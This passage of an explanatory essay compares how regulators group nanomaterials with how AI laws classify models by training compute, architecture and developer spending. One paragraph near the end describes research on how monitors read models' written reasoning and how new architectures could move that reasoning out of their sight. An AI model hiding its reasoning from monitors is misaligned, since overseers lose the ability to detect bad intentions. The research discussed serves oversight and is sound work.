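| Fibre length | Fibres above and below a length known to change the hazard, such as 15 micrometres | For a nanoform with fibres on both sides of the limit, assuming the worst case |

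ECHA gives the 15-micrometre limit only as an example, but it agrees with the fibre hypothesis described earlier. ECHA applies the same principle to particle size if an effect of the substance is known to begin at a certain size. It gives no numerical limits for surface area because they would depend on the material.

A coating can make up a large share of a nanoparticle's volume, which helps to explain why surface treatment matters so much. OECD's *Grouping and Read-Across for the Hazard Assessment of Manufactured Nanomaterials* (2016), the report of an expert meeting in Brussels, includes Harald Bresch's calculation that a surface layer 2 nanometres thick has about the same volume as the 16-nanometre-wide particle underneath. About half of a "coated titanium dioxide" particle may therefore be something other than titanium dioxide.

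These defaults would reduce the 120 hypothetical titanium dioxide nanoforms described earlier to 24 sets of five sizes each (3 shapes × 2 crystal forms × 4 coatings), if the three shapes fall into different categories and the four coatings are chemically dissimilar. The company would avoid four-fifths of the testing, but only if it could justify assessing the five sizes together.

### How similar is similar enough?

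ECHA does not say how large a difference in size is too large. One solution is to fix the boundaries in advance, as in a Swiss proposal that Tobias Walser presented at the Brussels meeting. It would sort particles into two size classes, below 20 nanometres and from 20 to 500. Fixed classes are easy to name and enforce, but these would separate particles of 19 and 21 nanometres while grouping those of 21 and 499. Walser acknowledged that the borders might be difficult to define, but saw no other way to reduce nanomaterials to a manageable number.

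*Rationale and decision rules behind the ECETOC NanoApp* (2020) describes a different tool, commissioned by the industry-funded centre behind DF4nanoGrouping. It compares nanoforms in pairs and allows a set only if every pair is similar enough. Suppose the largest acceptable difference in size is a factor of 1.5, and a company makes particles of 20, 28 and 40 nanometres. The 28-nanometre particles are similar enough to both of the others, but the 20- and 40-nanometre particles differ by a factor of two, so all three can't share a set. The company has to choose whether to group the 28-nanometre particles with the smaller or the larger ones. A set of 20 nanoforms requires 190 comparisons, which is why the developers wrote software for it.

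If two nanoforms differ on paper by slightly more than the tool allows, it calls for laboratory tests, mostly of how fast the nanoforms dissolve and how reactive their surfaces are. In rare cases, it calls for a short inhalation study in rodents.

The developers have a sensible argument for allowing some difference. Laboratories that measure the same particles under electron microscopes can disagree by a factor of up to 1.5, so a stricter size limit would often separate nanoforms because of measurement error. If the toxicity of two nanoforms probably differs by less than the normal scatter of a test, testing both would reveal little.

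Other thresholds are supported by less evidence. The tool allows the amount of surface treatment to differ by up to a factor of five if the laboratory tests agree, but its developers found no animal study of two nanoforms that differed in this way, and they called the threshold provisional. ECHA had not formally endorsed the tool when the developers published it.

OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) summarises a review by the German authorities five years after the nano-specific requirements took effect. The authorities concluded that sets of similar nanoforms were too complex for companies to apply with certainty. They also found that ECHA had checked only a few of the registrations that cover nanoforms, and that companies often didn't update old registrations because they were not required to. Nobody has to register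 a nanoform that a customer makes from an ordinary powder.

ECHA has since begun checking registrations of nanoscale titanium dioxide. It also started a two-year project to write enforceable criteria for which nanomaterials count as the same, beginning with a review of more than 1,000 papers and then testing a draft decision tree on case studies. Five years of practice had evidently not settled how similar the members of a set must be, and in mid-2025 the European Commission was planning a revision of REACH that would address the problems with sets.

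### Why a set differs from read-across

A company can group nanoforms into a set only if one justification covers every endpoint. If it needs one argument for the lungs and another for the gut, ECHA requires it to report the nanoforms separately. It still may not have to repeat every test, because it can use read-across to fill data gaps one endpoint at a time.

Di Cristo and colleagues studied seven silicas. A company could use their results in a read-across argument about the gut, but it could not register the seven as a set because the evidence on the liver is mixed. Several would start in separate sets anyway because of their coatings.

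A set is therefore much easier to invalidate than a read-across argument. If one member turns out to affect the liver differently, the company has to redefine the set, even if the members are alike in every other respect. A read-across argument about the gut would still hold.

Read-across, which has a counterpart in the EU's code of practice for AI models, still requires some testing. At the Brussels meeting, Jenny Holmqvist of ECHA described the agency's procedure for nanoforms of one substance. A company first measures the properties of each nanoform and forms provisional groups. It then lists the missing data and proposes a reason why a source material's result should apply to the target. If necessary, it runs further tests to check that reason. If the reason fails, the company must find a better one or test the target directly.

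Read-across can predict either harm or safety. Andrew Worth of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre told the meeting that predicting safety generally requires stronger proof. This is reasonable because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm.

QSAR models, which use equations to predict a substance's properties from its structure, are further from acceptance. A draft of ECHA's guidance on read-across between nanoforms gave no specific advice on using them for nanomaterials, because the science did not yet support any.

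### Carbon nanotubes: caution or a penalty for missing data?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed one type of carbon nanotube, MWCNT-7 (called Mitsui-7 in the discussion of fibres above), as possibly carcinogenic to humans. The agency judged all other carbon nanotubes "not classifiable", meaning the evidence was too weak to say either way.

Evidence is scarce. In their 2025 review, Rasmussen and colleagues knew of only four published inhalation studies of nanotubes that lasted at least 90 days and met OECD standards. They cover three products, and only MWCNT-7 has been through a full cancer study of this kind. The products also differ considerably. MWCNT-7 consists of stiff, mostly separate tubes 70 to 170 nanometres wide, while NC7000, another of the three, consists of tubes 5 to 15 nanometres wide that clump together.

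By 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded that it could not define a category for carbon nanotubes. Its scientists told the Brussels meeting that length, surface chemistry, purity and leftover metal from manufacturing might all affect toxicity, and that a single sample usually contains tubes of many lengths. The EPA mostly assessed nanotubes as "poorly soluble respirable particles", one of its 56 categories for new chemicals. It inferred the inhalation toxicity of untested multi-walled nanotubes from studies of just two products.

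Manufacturers of batteries for electric vehicles now want to use large quantities of nanotubes because they improve the electrodes. Workers may inhale the nanotubes when machines cut the coated sheets. Rasmussen and colleagues describe an application to the EPA for new multi-walled nanotubes intended for this use. The agency used data on a similar nanotube, MWCNT-7, to estimate that exposure would cause 2.0 to 6.8 extra cancers per million people. It accepts only risks below one per million. The EPA approved the nanotubes but required manufacturers to enclose every process to keep them out of workplace air, and it set strict rules for protective equipment.

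Rasmussen and colleagues think such decisions may be too conservative. MWCNT-7 is the most potent nanotube tested in 90-day inhalation studies, and the new nanotubes were almost certainly a different product, because the applicant makes its own. The EPA also tends to combine cautious estimates of toxicity and exposure, which makes the final figure more cautious than either. Enclosing the standard steps of battery manufacturing is expensive. A company could replace the analogue with its own 90-day study, but many can't afford one, so on this reading manufacturers pay for the lack of data whether or not their product is dangerous.

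The EPA also has good reason to be cautious. The applicant kept the properties of its nanotubes confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble MWCNT-7. If cancer risk is proportional to potency, the new nanotubes would have to be less than about a seventh as potent as MWCNT-7 to bring the higher estimate below one per million, or less than half as potent for the lower estimate. They may well be, but thinness alone would not make them safe, as the lung cancers in Wylie and Korchevskiy's compilation showed. Asbestos cancers also tend to appear decades after exposure, so evidence from workers would come far too late.

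Enclosure seems a reasonable response to an untested fibre, but the risk figures are little help in judging whether these particular nanotubes cause cancer. The restriction gives someone a reason to pay for the missing study. Unfortunately, a small nanotube producer might have to fund it while the battery manufacturer, which may be better able to afford it, saves the money.

The European Union drew a broader class than the cancer agency did. In October 2024, following a German proposal, it classified multi-walled carbon tubes as presumed human carcinogens if they are at least 5 micrometres long, from 30 nanometres to just under 3 micrometres wide, and more than three times as long as they are wide. The class includes untested products with these dimensions but excludes NC7000, which is too thin. The lower limit on width is close to the 37 nanometres that Wylie and Korchevskiy found for nanotubes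 that caused mesothelioma.

Japanese experiments support grouping nanotubes by their dimensions. Akihiko Hirose reported at the Brussels meeting that researchers had injected several types of nanotube into rats' abdomens and observed the rats for a year. The nanotubes' potential to cause cancer seemed to depend on the number of long fibres. A quicker test on macrophage-like cells was less dependable. It measured an inflammatory signal that depended mainly on length but did not always match how potently the nanotubes caused mesothelioma. Hirose suspected that durability or rigidity also mattered.

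MWCNT-7 is therefore the basis for three different decisions. The cancer agency limited its finding to MWCNT-7, the EU extended the hazard classification to tubes of similar dimensions, and the EPA used MWCNT-7's toxicity to estimate the risk from nanotubes whose dimensions are not public. The EU's class has better scientific support than the EPA's, because it rests on a known mechanism and anyone with a microscope can check whether a product belongs to it.

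### Titanium dioxide: read-across and the cancer label

Titanium dioxide has far more test data than nanotubes, but it is still not easy to group. National Law Review's *OECD Publishes Case Study on Grouping and Read-Across for the Genotoxicity* (2018) describes a trial in which the Joint Research Centre used read-across to predict DNA damage, as Lamon's team did. The evidence came from the comet assay, in which an electric field pulls broken DNA out of a cell's nucleus to form a visible tail.

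The Joint Research Centre applied ECHA's procedure successfully, with slight changes, and used statistical methods to find which differences between the nanoforms mattered. It concluded that structural similarity alone is not enough to judge whether nanomaterials are similar. For example, the nanoform NM101 had no coating, but 9% of it was impurities, and its results fell between those of coated and uncoated titanium dioxide. A simple rule would have grouped it with the other uncoated forms. The NanoApp's developers cite this case to support their rule that two nanoforms normally need further tests if either contains 3% or more of impurities and additives.

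The dispute over whether titanium dioxide causes cancer involved a much broader class. According to European Coatings, the French agency ANSES proposed in 2016 to classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled, and ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee supported a classification in 2017. In 2019 the European Commission listed it as "suspected of causing cancer by inhalation" in powders where at least 1% of particles measure 10 micrometres or less. The 10 micrometre limit is 100 times the upper limit for a nanomaterial, so the class included ordinary fine powders as well as nanoforms, whatever their crystal structure or coating.

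Manufacturers, importers and users challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022. The court found that the Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the reliability of a key study. The study had exposed rats to a large amount of dust, and ECHA's committee had to judge whether this had overloaded their lungs. The error was in the committee's calculation, which used the density of single particles. Clumps of nanoparticles are less dense and take up more space, so the overload may have been worse than the committee thought. If so, the rats' tumours would be weaker evidence of danger at ordinary doses.

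Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* summarises the General Court's second reason. Under EU law, a substance can be classified as a carcinogen only if causing cancer is one of its intrinsic properties. This test is difficult for particles because the harm may depend on their size, clumping and amount in the lungs as well as their chemistry.

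France and the Commission appealed the annulment. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the EU's highest court, recommended overturning it, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) upheld it on August 1. The judges held that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review, but that the annulment was still justified. As eco-institut (2025) explains, they agreed that ECHA's committee had not considered every relevant aspect of the study. The classification and its warning labels stopped applying immediately.

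The ruling concerned how the authorities assessed the evidence and did not establish that inhaled titanium dioxide is safe. foodwatch's *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the ruling a setback for public health. The campaign group also accuses industry lobbies of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the nanoforms. If that is true, missing data helped the industry here but led to stricter controls for the companies that applied to the EPA. How a regulator treats missing data can affect the outcome as much as the choice between grouping and individual testing. A company has little reason to test its nanoforms if it expects gaps in the evidence to prevent a classification.

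### The case for judging each product separately

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a policy of considering the characteristics and intended use of each product, rather than treating nanomaterials as safe or harmful in general. *U.S. Federal Agency Interests and Key Considerations for New Approach Methodologies* (Petersen, Ceger and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the FDA, the EPA and other American agencies. It concluded that safety assessment must be case by case, partly because the definition of a nanomaterial varies between agencies. The same material can also pose different risks depending on how people use it and how it enters the body. For example, the FDA does not expect the nanoclays in food packaging to migrate into the food.

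But a regulator can review each product separately without requiring tests. Petersen and colleagues note that the EPA's chemicals office reviews every new nanomaterial individually, but the law does not require companies to test a chemical before they apply. In 2016 the agency said that fewer than 15% of applications for new chemicals included toxicity data. Its reviewers used chemical analogues and categories to fill the gaps, as they later did for the battery nanotubes. The EPA's pesticide office comes closer to individual testing, since it requires toxicity data before it registers a product.

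The agencies also don't think that testing every variant in animals is feasible, so Petersen and colleagues recommend faster tests on cells and in test tubes. The American approach still involves grouping, but reviewers do it privately and for one application at a time. This lets them consider the details of a product but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether they chose a good analogue.

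Different nanomaterials often end up under similar controls even when they are assessed separately. The EPA has reviewed almost 300 applications for nanoscale materials since 2005. Because data are limited, its orders typically require protective equipment for workers, forbid releases into surface water or directly into the air, and restrict each material to the uses in its application.

European reviews of cosmetics have used grouping more openly. Speaking for himself at the Brussels meeting, Qasim Chaudhry, a member of the EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety, described three of the committee's opinions. In one, the committee assessed 15 titanium dioxide materials for sunscreens and sorted them into three groups by crystal form and by how strongly they react to light. It accepted their use on skin, with limits on the amount of the anatase form and on reactivity to light. It did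 not recommend them for powders or sprays that people might inhale.

The committee based this decision partly on the groups, but mainly on evidence that the particles did not get through the skin or damage it. If no particles reach the internal organs, it matters much less whether all 15 materials would have the same effects there. The committee reached a similar conclusion about zinc oxide nanoparticles, which showed no sign of passing through the skin. Any zinc that did get through was probably dissolved and negligible compared with the amount already in the body. Again, the committee did not recommend sprays.

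The committee found too little evidence to call the silica materials either safe or unsafe. The 23 materials were easy to sort into four broad groups by how they were made and whether their surfaces repelled water. But the toxicity data were patchy, and the evidence that silica does not penetrate the skin did not cover the water-repellent forms. Read-across was impossible because no group had a material tested well enough to serve as the source.

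Chaudhry still said that an agreed grouping framework would help both companies and regulators, but that it should cover the skin and the gut as well as the lungs. European decisions on titanium dioxide show why. The EU banned it as a food additive in 2022, while the committee had accepted the sunscreen materials for use on skin but not in sprays. A single label for the substance could not reflect all of these decisions, even if every nanoform were identical.

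### The OECD's new guidance

The OECD published guidance on grouping chemicals in 2007 and 2014, but at first it could not offer specific advice on nanomaterials, even after two workshops on the subject. Rasmussen and colleagues say later European research projects, including GRACIOUS, provided enough knowledge to write that advice.

The third edition of OECD's *Guidance on Grouping of Chemicals* now covers grouping nanomaterials. It also emphasizes how chemicals cause harm more than earlier editions did, and describes new methods for measuring how well read-across performs and how uncertain its predictions are. This is a considerable change from 2016, when Tomasz Puzyn and Agnieszka Gajewicz warned the Brussels meeting that the results of read-across often depended on which expert did it.

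The guidance does not oblige any regulator to accept a particular group. Countries in the OECD's system for sharing test data must recognise a study that follows an official test method and good laboratory practice, wherever it was done. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, this obligation does not cover guidance documents. A company that tests a nanomaterial in this way can use the result in many countries, but it may have to defend a read-across argument separately in each one.

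## Sorting AI models by training compute and architecture

Regulators took years to decide which properties should define a class of nanomaterials, and they still disagree about several. For AI models, lawmakers almost immediately settled on training compute as a descriptor, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In October 2023, an American executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

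### Why compute came first

The main attraction of training compute is that developers can estimate it before they train a model, because they have to budget for the thousands of specialised chips that a large training run needs. Test scores are available only after training, and user numbers only after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that regulators can therefore use compute to ask for precautions in time, such as guarding the training run against theft.

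Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can check it without seeing a developer's data or designs. It reflects a developer's spending too. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in computing alone and a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms.

Training compute is relevant to harm because of its link to *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better at other tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, a few get worse before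 they get better as models grow, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

Compute is an imperfect guide to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and these imperfections compound. If each of these correlations were 0.9 in strength and compute had no other connection with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, and compute would account for only about half of the variation in risk. These figures are invented, since nobody has a good measure of risk, but Heim and Koessler also call compute a "very crude proxy".

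A fibre's length is part of what injures the lung, whereas training compute only describes how a model was made. People also can't determine training compute from the finished model.

### How to count the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

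In a *dense* model, every token passes through all the parameters. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them, so N is much smaller than the total. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

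C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier, is well above it:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
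| Side of the EU line | Below | Above |

DeepSeek's technical report lists scores of 88.5% for V3 and 88.6% for Llama on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, and shows V3 well ahead in mathematics. Training Llama took more than 11 times as much compute as training V3. If the law counted all of V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, V3's training compute would be 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which, like Llama's, is above the law's threshold.

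The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. This method is easier for an outsider, but the result depends heavily on the last two figures. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the total is 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the peak for 16-bit arithmetic, or 9.9 × 10²⁴ using the peak for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the training. The second figure is almost exactly at the EU threshold and three times the estimate from the formula. An outside check like this can catch a tenfold error by a developer, but it can't determine whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it.

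The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The total must include fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer then discards. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the first large training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The EU's broader count suits current practice better, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, than they did in early 2024.

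### Getting into and out of the EU's class

The EU uses training compute as a criterion for two classes of AI model. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

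The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class. Their developers have to evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

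The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", for which the law uses training compute as a proxy. A model meets the legal test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers must estimate compute before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the compute threshold.

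According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit test results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. They end if the Commission accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

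A developer can't use safeguards, such as a promise to filter dangerous requests, to argue that a model should leave the class, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and safeguards only help to manage it. In toxicological terms, this is mainly a hazard class. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have belonged in the class in 2024, and there might be a good case for removing it now, but someone has to make that case with evidence about the individual model.

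The Commission can also add a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria for doing so. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

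These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

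### The California and New York thresholds

President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, which left regulation to the states. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the training cost more than $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

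A year later, Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which still relies on compute. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each such model before releasing it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

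New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold. Amendments brought it close to California's law and added the same revenue test. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### How many models will cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, they expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance that the number will be between 103 and 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with a range of 45 to 148.

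To get these figures, they projected the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes by extrapolating the 2017–2023 pattern. Most training compute goes to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the biggest one used about 90% of it.

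The number of models that the EU will regulate could be lower or higher than the forecast. Some of the 165 will never be on the European market, and some may be image or video generators that the law treats differently. But the underlying database includes only notable models, and the forecast excludes modified versions, which may also need assessment. If all 165 fell under the EU rules and the evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, there would be four or five models per person.

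Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the workload steady. Such a threshold makes sense for finding new dangers, but it is a poor way to decide when old ones have passed, because a model that drops out of the class is as capable as it was before. If it could help someone attack a power grid in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, unless the grid's defences have improved.

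### Where compute and capability come apart

Sara Hooker, the most prominent critic of compute thresholds, was head of the research lab Cohere For AI when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones. For example, she ranks Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, above the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

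These two models differ less in training compute than in size. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, a difference of about five times, compared with more than 20 times in parameters. The example is therefore partly an argument against using parameter counts. But a fivefold reduction in compute within a year is still large for a law that may stand for a decade.

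Heim and Koessler expected improving algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but even gradual change adds up over the life of a law. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would match one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

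The Commission can change the compute threshold, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, for example if models just above the threshold prove harmless or if the rules start to burden small developers.

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, so a student of one of the strongest models in the world can count as a small model. The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust the compute count whenever a developer builds a model from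 an existing one.

Developers can also use compute after training, at *inference*, when the model is answering a request. A model may do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU, American and British threshold regimes all ignore inference. Ansari suggests that a capability which would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at inference. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration and won't hold for every task, but extra compute at inference clearly can reduce the training compute needed. The same trained model can be more or less dangerous depending on how much compute its user applies to each answer, just as its abilities depend on the tools it has.

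Specialised biology models are a different kind of exception, because they can be hazardous without being good at anything else. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, can generate new genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU threshold for systemic risk. Evo 2 probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines either, since it can't generate language or images. Even if Evo 2 isn't dangerous, a more hazardous model of the same size would fall outside the rules for the same reasons.

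The American executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This sensible design resembles the endpoint-specific groups that toxicologists use. It applies a lower threshold to one kind of harm without bringing in thousands of harmless chatbots. Unfortunately, the threshold ended when the order was revoked.

### Staying under the line

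A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that developers may adjust their models to fall under the EU threshold without making them any less dangerous. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is hard to game. A developer who trains a model for less time gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wants. By contrast, a developer could lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much real ability.

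Their reply works if everything else stays the same. It is weaker against distillation and heavy use of inference, which let a developer reduce the training compute that the law counts while keeping much of the capability. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to include both in their calculations. But the savings vary from case to case, so the corrected figure would be a less certain estimate of compute, which was already a proxy. It would also lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

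Because of the permitted error, a developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The Commission expects developers near the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use, but an outside check is unlikely to detect a difference this small.

It is hard to tell whether developers are already keeping models under the line to avoid regulation. Many no longer publish their training compute, and efficient models are also cheaper to run, so a company has good reasons to build one whatever the law requires. DeepSeek-V3 being under the EU line is not evidence of avoidance, because the company had limited access to advanced chips and so had good reason to use less compute anyway.

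### Does architecture predict harm?

Architecture is the arrangement of a model's parameters and the order in which it uses them. Besides dense and mixture-of-experts models, there are *recurrent* models, which carry a running summary from one step to the next, and *diffusion* models, which start with noise or blanks and refine the whole output over several rounds. A regulator could learn a model's architecture as early as its compute, so architecture would be a convenient descriptor if it predicted harm.

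There is little sign that architecture predicts the harm a model might do. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have different architectures but similar benchmark scores. Diffusion models were long associated with fake images, but some now write text, and other kinds of model also produce images. What a model can output is a better guide to harm than how it produces the output. The Commission seems to agree, since its definition of a general-purpose model refers to language, images and video but not architecture.

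Architecture affects how to count compute. Using total parameters would overstate the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, by a factor of 18, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Using total parameters would understate compute for a model that passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, because each pass uses the parameters again.

The most plausible link between architecture and hazard concerns oversight. Many current models reason in written text before they answer, and a monitor can check that text for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warn that new architectures could let models do this reasoning in internal numbers instead, leaving much less for a monitor to read. Like the fibre hypothesis, their argument proposes a testable mechanism. It predicts the loss of a safeguard,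 but does not show that such a model would be more capable of harm or more inclined to it.

Stronger evidence would come from an experiment like the one with milled asbestos, which changed only the length of the fibres. Researchers would train several models that differ only in architecture, using the same data and compute, and then test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Comparisons of architectures usually measure loss and ordinary benchmark scores, because developers want to improve those. Until someone compares architectures for hazards in this way, a regulator has no good reason to treat a mixture-of-experts model as safer or more dangerous than a dense one.

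### A first filter

Heim and Koessler agree with much of Hooker's criticism but think she misjudges what compute thresholds are for. In their view, compute should be used only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of each model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to American environmental assessments, in which assessors first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and investigate further only if it does.

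*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute thresholds by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, and basing them on a poor proxy for risk is a serious problem. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model. If a compute threshold for registration wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider negligible compared with the risks that a register might help governments notice.

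This argument fits California's reporting duties better than the EU's rules. Evaluating a model thoroughly and securing it against theft costs much more than filling in a form, so a false alarm is more expensive in the EU, although a developer can contest it. The larger problem, though, is the dangerous models that fall below the threshold. Neither defence of thresholds does much to solve this, because examining the models above the threshold more closely can't reveal a dangerous one below it. The EU can designate such a model, but only after somebody has noticed it.

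Nanotoxicologists faced the same problem and responded by running animal tests on materials that their scheme had labelled harmless. A regulator could similarly run the full set of dangerous-capability tests on a sample of models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP each year. If some of them performed like models above the line, the regulator would know that the line was too high and roughly how often it misclassified models. This would cost far less than testing every model, and it would provide data on much of what Hooker and her critics dispute.

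### Regulating developers instead of models

Another response is to classify companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They suggest that rules could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. The company would be answerable for its practices as a whole, much as a large bank is.

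Basing the rules on a company's total spending has advantages. A company can't escape them by keeping one training run small or by distilling a large model into a smaller one, because neither changes that total much. The rules would also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases. Many precautions, such as good security, protection for whistleblowers and a procedure for stopping a dangerous experiment, apply company-wide, to all of its models.

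A spending test could miss small developers with dangerous models. Some influential AI companies have few employees, and a nonprofit that builds a biology model may spend only a fraction of $1 billion. Falling computing prices will make such cases more common. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power available per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. If rental prices follow, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028. A spending test would also cover a large company that spends heavily on harmless AI.

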